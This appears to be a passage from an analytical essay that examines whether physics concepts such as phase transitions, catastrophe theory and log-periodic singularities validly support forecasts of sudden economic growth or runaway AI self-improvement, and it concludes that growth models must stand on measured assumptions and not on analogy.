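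Ord would add generation times to the list, and suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long each round of their main training processes takes. These times alone would not identify a runaway loop, because a company may be able to shorten them for a while without crossing any threshold. But they would help show how quickly a loop could develop, and unlike growth rates, they do not depend on the scale used to measure capability.

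## Whether the analogy carries over from physics

Writers on technological acceleration often borrow analogies as well as equations from physics. Galor compares the take-off of modern growth to water boiling in a kettle, and Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Such a comparison may only help readers picture a model. But it can also serve as an argument, which resemblance alone is not enough to support: matter changes abruptly at a critical point, economies resemble matter in some respects, and so economies will probably change abruptly too.

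### What an analogy has to supply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the familiar system the source and the less familiar one the target, and reviews several accounts of when an inference from one to the other is sound. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions:

- The source and target have observable features in common.
- In the source, those features have a causal connection with the feature that the argument transfers.
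- Nobody has shown that an essential property or cause in the source is missing from the target.

Physicists once developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a fluid. The analogy failed Hesse's third condition when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Paul Bartha's conditions, from 2010, are looser. The source must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the transferred feature, but this connection can be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between the two. These conditions allow arguments like Benjamin Franklin's in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause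 linking those properties to the attraction.

Shared equations alone support a narrower kind of inference. The voltage across a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow of water times a constant. Someone who has checked both laws can infer from the pipe that doubling the voltage doubles the current, because doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow. This works only for consequences of the equation, so the fact that a cut pipe leaks gives no reason to expect a cut wire to leak. It also works only because measurements on wires have confirmed the equation.

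Physicists understand well what makes a phase transition sharp. Iron magnetises sharply because each atom tends to align with its neighbours and there are enormous numbers of atoms. An economist who wants to argue by analogy that an economy can change as sharply has to find a comparable influence among a comparable number of parts, and a chart that bends upwards is at most a reason to start looking for them.

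### Catastrophe theory

Social scientists have tried to import a theory of sudden change before. In 1972 the French mathematician René Thom published a theory of systems that settle wherever some potential, such as energy, is lowest, while a few control variables change slowly. Thom's theorem states that with up to four control variables, there are only seven typical ways for the resting states to merge or disappear. He called these the elementary catastrophes. The simplest is the fold, or saddle-node, and the next is the cusp:

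dx/dt = a + bx − x³

The earlier example of hysteresis used b = 3. If b is negative, there is only one steady state, and x changes smoothly with a. If b is positive, x jumps when a passes a critical value, which is 0.25 at b = 0.75 and 2 at b = 3. A larger b delays the jump and makes it bigger.

Zeeman's *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article in *Scientific American*, presented the theory as a possible mathematical language for biology and the social sciences. One of its examples is a quarrel, in which x runs from tears to fury, a rises with anger and falls with fear, and b rises with both. Calm people can have a rational discussion. Once both emotions are strong, the middle ground becomes unstable, and each person has to choose between invective and apology. A timid person who has made one concession after another may suddenly lose their temper. Zeeman advises people to state their case and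 leave if an argument is likely to arouse both emotions.

The same article describes a machine made from a cardboard disk and two rubber bands. As the free end of one band moves slowly, the disk turns smoothly and then suddenly swings to the other side. The theory applies to this machine because the disk rests where the energy in the stretched bands is lowest, and it swings when that minimum disappears. A physicist could use the stiffness of the bands to calculate where the jump occurs.

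No known quantity is minimised in a quarrel. This matters less for a model with a single variable, because any equation dx/dt = f(x) has a potential, equal to minus the integral of f. (With two variables, a potential exists only if each affects the other's rate of change equally strongly.) But the quarrel model has no independently tested equation. Zeeman infers the cusp from the observation that people who are both angry and afraid can either attack or back down. The theorem describes the shape near the critical point only up to a smooth stretching of the axes, so it cannot predict how angry a person must be before their behaviour suddenly changes.

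In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked applied catastrophe theory, arguing that it had accomplished far less than was claimed for it. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, lists them among the critics of Zeeman's 1974 model of stock-market bubbles and crashes. He also reports the broader criticism that many applications violated the theory's assumptions or were questionable in other ways. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blames much of the hostility toward the theory on overly simple applications that were unsuited to statistical testing.

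Rosser concedes that there was a fad for catastrophe theory, with exaggerated claims and some inappropriate applications, but argues that economists overreacted. By 2003, hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned the theory for a decade, and one economist had used it without naming it. Its reputation held up better among mathematicians. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives economists a step-by-step procedure for using the theory, but finds that following the procedure shows how limited the theory's relevance is.

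Rosser is right that the mathematics survived, but this does little to settle the dispute. Hassler Whitney had identified the fold and the cusp by 1955, well before Thom's book, and an economist who derives a fold from assumptions about wages or schooling can check it directly. Rosser's own example is Gerard Debreu, who in 1970 distinguished ordinary market economies from critical ones, in which a slow change in conditions can make the equilibrium jump. Debreu likewise derived this possibility from the theory of markets, without needing a resemblance to anything physical.

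### Waves before a critical date

Models of growth have borrowed more heavily from the physics of critical points. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, took a hyperbola like von Foerster's and added waves to it:

p(t) = A + (T − t)^z [B + C cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)]

Here p is population, T is the critical date, and the exponent z sets the overall acceleration. The waves get shorter as T approaches. With ω = 6.3, each is about 2.7 times shorter than the last, so a peak 1,000 years before T would be followed by peaks 370, 136 and 50 years before it. Physicists call this pattern log-periodic. Johansen and Sornette point to similar waves in models of breaking materials, swirling fluids and the formation of black holes, and in prices before stock-market crashes.

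Their best fit to world population from AD 0 to 1998 put the critical date at 2056. A second fit gave 2079, and a curve without waves gave 2078. They then added or dropped a few data points at either end. All the versions except the one that stopped in 1970 gave compatible results, which they summarise as 2052, give or take 10 years. A more elaborate formula, fitted to 210 years of the Dow Jones index of American shares, gave 2053.

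The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Adding the waves made the typical error about four times smaller, but it also raised the number of adjustable parameters from four to seven. With these values, the whole period contains only about three and a half waves, and the part before 1500, which covers more than one full wave, rests on three population estimates. The versions of the data overlap almost entirely, so they are not separate tests.

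Many solutions fit the Dow Jones data almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette kept only those with parameters similar to the ones they had found for the periods before earlier crashes. This required ω to lie between 4.5 and 9, and they placed most confidence in values near the middle of that range. Five fits remained, and the best had ω = 6.5. This value is close to the 6.3 for population partly because of how they selected the fits.

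The formula also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, so the earlier forecast was not far off, but assuming steady growth of 6 percent a year from 2000 would have predicted that level as well. The later forecast reflects the predicted acceleration, since it required growth of about 15 percent a year from 2019. Johansen and Sornette warned that such extrapolations become unreliable near the critical date.

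Population growth had already peaked around 1970, about 80 years before the predicted critical date. They attribute this to friction and finite-size effects, which round off every real critical point, and note that 80 years is only 4 percent of the period they studied. This is the weakest step in their argument. For the mean-field magnet, theory predicts that the width of the rounding is roughly 1/√N of the critical temperature for N atoms. A magnet with about 600 atoms would have rounding of 4 percent. With one atom for each of the 3.7 billion people alive in 1970, the rounding would be equivalent to about 12 days out of two thousand years. This comparison is only rough, but without some rule for the width of the rounding, a slowdown at almost any time would be compatible with almost any critical date. Kremer's account, in which rising incomes led people to have fewer children, explains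 the slowdown without a critical point.

### Do crashes have an exponent in common?

Universality would be a good reason to trust a crude model of growth, because the model could get most of the details wrong and still predict the right exponent. Researchers can check this against many stock-market crashes, but against only one history of world population.

In 2000 Johansen, Sornette and Olivier Ledoit proposed a model in which traders copy whether their neighbours buy or sell, much as atoms in a magnet align with the atoms around them. As imitation spreads over longer distances, the risk of a crash rises as a power of the time remaining, and the price climbs ever faster, which compensates investors for that risk.

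Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017) conclude in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* that crashes do not form a universality class in the physicist's sense, which would require them to have the same critical exponent. The exponents for the crashes of 1987 and 1997 differ by less than 5 percent, but the value for 1929 is substantially different, and another study found no preferred value in 88 years of Dow Jones data. They also point out that Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette assumed the form of the rising risk because magnets behave that way, and that nobody derived it from the behaviour of traders.

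The long-run growth data don't support the analogy any better. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves without waves and found an exponent of −0.27 for the Dow Jones and −1.3 for the S&P, another index of American shares. The two series cover different periods, but if the exponent were a fundamental property of American capitalism, it should hardly depend on the choice of index.

Jhun and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that many different networks in which some traders influence much larger groups than others can produce log-periodic waves, each with its own exponent. They regard this as a causal explanation of crashes because changing the network would change the risk of a crash. The explanation suggests, for example, that a trading halt may fail to prevent a crash, since it leaves the network unchanged and alerts everybody at once that the market is in danger.

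This is a useful hypothesis, and researchers could test it by finding out which traders copy one another. The waves are weaker evidence, because the model's developers chose a formula with waves after seeing that prices oscillate before crashes. Only the exact spacing of the waves is a prediction, and Sornette accepts that several mechanisms could produce it. Even if the hypothesis is right about markets, world population has no obvious counterpart to a network of traders who copy one another's orders.

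### Counting revolutions

A looser use of "phase transition" comes from big history, which treats the history of the universe, life and humanity as one story. The Russian researcher Alexander Panov listed major turning points in the history of life and civilisation, called them phase transitions, and plotted how often they occur. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, treats Panov's term as a synonym for the "paradigm shifts" of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He applies Panov's method to a list that Kurzweil took from Theodore Modis, with 27 entries from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The result is

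rate of shifts per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. The formula gives about one shift per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29. It explains 99.9 percent of the variation in the series, and becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev notes that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential although it is a hyperbola.

A list of events can produce this curve even if nothing in the world is accelerating. If each event is half as far from some date as the one before, the gap after an event T years before that date is T/2, so the rate of events is exactly 2/T. Someone who lists memorable events in their life from 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago will get this curve, with the singularity at today's date. People remember the recent past in more detail, and historians have more records of it, so lists of important events tend to have fewer entries further back, in roughly this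 pattern.

Modis's list shows how this can happen. A single entry, dated to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion, the first plants on land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. These developments span more than 200 million years, and separating them would raise the rate of events for that period about fivefold. The Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution and modern physics each have their own entry, although all three fall within the past six centuries.

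The close fit is also weak evidence. The rates on the list span about eight powers of ten, so on a logarithmic scale a curve could miss a typical point by a factor of 1.5 and still explain more than 99 percent of the variation. Korotayev stresses that Panov and Modis worked independently, in Moscow and Geneva, from different sources. That rules out copying, but two people living at the same time can easily share a bias towards recent events.

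A fair test would fix the rule for counting events before drawing the curve, then apply it to new events. Modis's last entry dates from about 1995, 34 years before 2029. If the distance to 2029 keeps halving, further shifts should have come around 2012, 2020 and late 2024, each as important as the invention of agriculture. The series has no rule for deciding whether they did. Someone who expects a singularity could find an advance in AI for each date, and a sceptic could deny that any of them ranks so high.

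### Where economies differ from matter

Critics often object that economies lack the conserved energy on which much of statistical physics relies. Jhun and colleagues cite a 2006 critique in which Mauro Gallegati and others point out that physicists' models often have particles exchanging a fixed total of energy, whereas money and other things people exchange are not conserved. Growing economies also never come to rest. This rules out any argument that locates a transition by comparing the energies of two states, but it still allows for bifurcations, which require only a rule for how a variable changes. The growth rate can have a steady state even if output does not. Physicists also study transitions in systems far from equilibrium, though Sornette notes that universality is usually much weaker in such systems.

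The small number of parts is a more serious problem. A handful of companies do most frontier AI research, and they differ in staff, computing power and strategy. Even in an economy with hundreds of similar industries, a phase transition would be noticeably blurred, and differences between the industries would smooth it further. For AI research, it seems best to drop the claim of a literal phase transition. A bifurcation can still occur in a single company, because it does not require a large number of parts.

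Unlike atoms, people can also anticipate a threshold and act before it is reached. For example, traders who know that a fall of a certain size will halt the market may rush to sell before the halt. Some economists conclude that human behaviour is too unstable for the methods of physics. A modeller can include expectations, as Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette did by having investors demand a reward for the risk of a crash. However, the threshold then depends on what people believe about it, and publishing a forecast could move the threshold.

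Catastrophe theory assumes that the control variables change slowly and the state adjusts quickly. In AI research both may move together, since better software lets companies automate more of the work. The model can account for this by making the automated share depend on software quality. Suppose, with the earlier values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, that machines do half the research now and take over another 5 percentage points with each doubling of software quality. Ignoring any other effect of the growing share, software growth slows by 38 percent over the first 4.4 doublings, then speeds up, and is back at its original rate after 8.9 doublings. The threshold is now the level of technology at which growth is slowest, and software progress alone is enough to carry research across it.

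A physicist can heat and cool the same piece of iron repeatedly, but the world has industrialised only once. It is therefore almost impossible to measure a critical exponent for the Industrial Revolution, or to learn how often similar conditions did not lead to industrialisation. The individual links in a growth model are easier to check, because economists can observe how research responds to extra staff in many industries, or how parents respond to faster technical change in many countries. Having many cases doesn't guarantee a consistent exponent, though, since crashes have happened many times and estimates of their exponents still differ.

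The last difficulty is that almost any fast change can be called a phase transition or a tipping point. Climate and social research have had the same problem. In 2023, Manjana Milkoreit warned that researchers were overusing the idea of social tipping points. The following year, Robert Kopp and colleagues argued that "tipping point" oversimplifies very different processes in nature and society, and conveys urgency without providing a good basis for action. They recommended more specific language.

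*A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* defines its term as a bifurcation followed by a move to a different kind of behaviour, and it rejects any literal comparison with the singularity inside a black hole. But its case for applying the idea to AI starts from similarities between a mathematical model and a speculative paragraph I. J. Good wrote in 1965, such as a turning point (the first ultraintelligent machine) and irreversibility (the last invention that people need make). To be informative, this or any similar claim about AI would have to name the state variable and the parameter, describe the steady states on each side of the threshold, and specify an observation that would count against it.

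### Thresholds that borrow only mathematics

Most of these difficulties matter only if a growth model relies on the comparison with physics. An economist can reply that it doesn't, because the model's threshold follows from assumptions about research, wages or families. On this view, sharing some mathematics with magnets doesn't make the model depend on physics, just as compound interest doesn't depend on biology because bacteria also grow exponentially.

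*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes Johansen and Sornette on critical points and describes a vertical asymptote as a way to model a phase transition, but its model doesn't depend on either. In the model, the growth rate of AI's intelligence is proportional to the intelligence of the engineers who build it. While the engineers are human, that rate is constant, and AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months. Once AI matches the engineers, it replaces them, and its growth rate then rises in proportion to its own intelligence. If people are 100 times as intelligent as AI at the start, AI replaces the engineers after 10 years and the singularity follows about two years later.

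Those dates depend on an assumption about engineering, and they would stay the same if the paper never mentioned phase transitions. If the growth rate rose only as the 0.1 power of AI's intelligence, the final stage would last about 22 years instead of two. Kendiukhov also shows that if it rose as the logarithm, there would be no singularity. Comparing AI with iron therefore doesn't answer the useful questions, which are whether smarter engineers speed up progress proportionally and whether processor performance, the paper's measure of AI, has much to do with intelligence.

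The condition for automated research to accelerate, sλ > β, likewise doesn't depend on the analogy with physics. It follows from how much research machines do (s), how strongly discoveries respond to extra effort (λ) and how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). A critic could refute the forecast by showing that λ is really 0.5, but not by showing that laboratories don't behave like magnets.

The philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones draws a similar distinction between analogies and models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. An analogy depends on how alike two systems are, but a model, even one that began with an analogy, is judged by how well it makes sense of the data. For example, physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid, but engineers still use the heat conduction equation that Joseph Fourier published in 1822 because it predicts temperatures correctly.

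This reply seems right, but an economist who gives up the analogy has to measure a model's details and cannot assume that they don't matter. Universality lets physicists ignore most details of a magnet near its critical point. Growth models have no comparable result, and several of their thresholds are sensitive to details. A low rate of independent discoveries can turn a sharp threshold into a gradual crossover, a fixed delay rules out a singularity, and a shortage of computing power can stop an acceleration.
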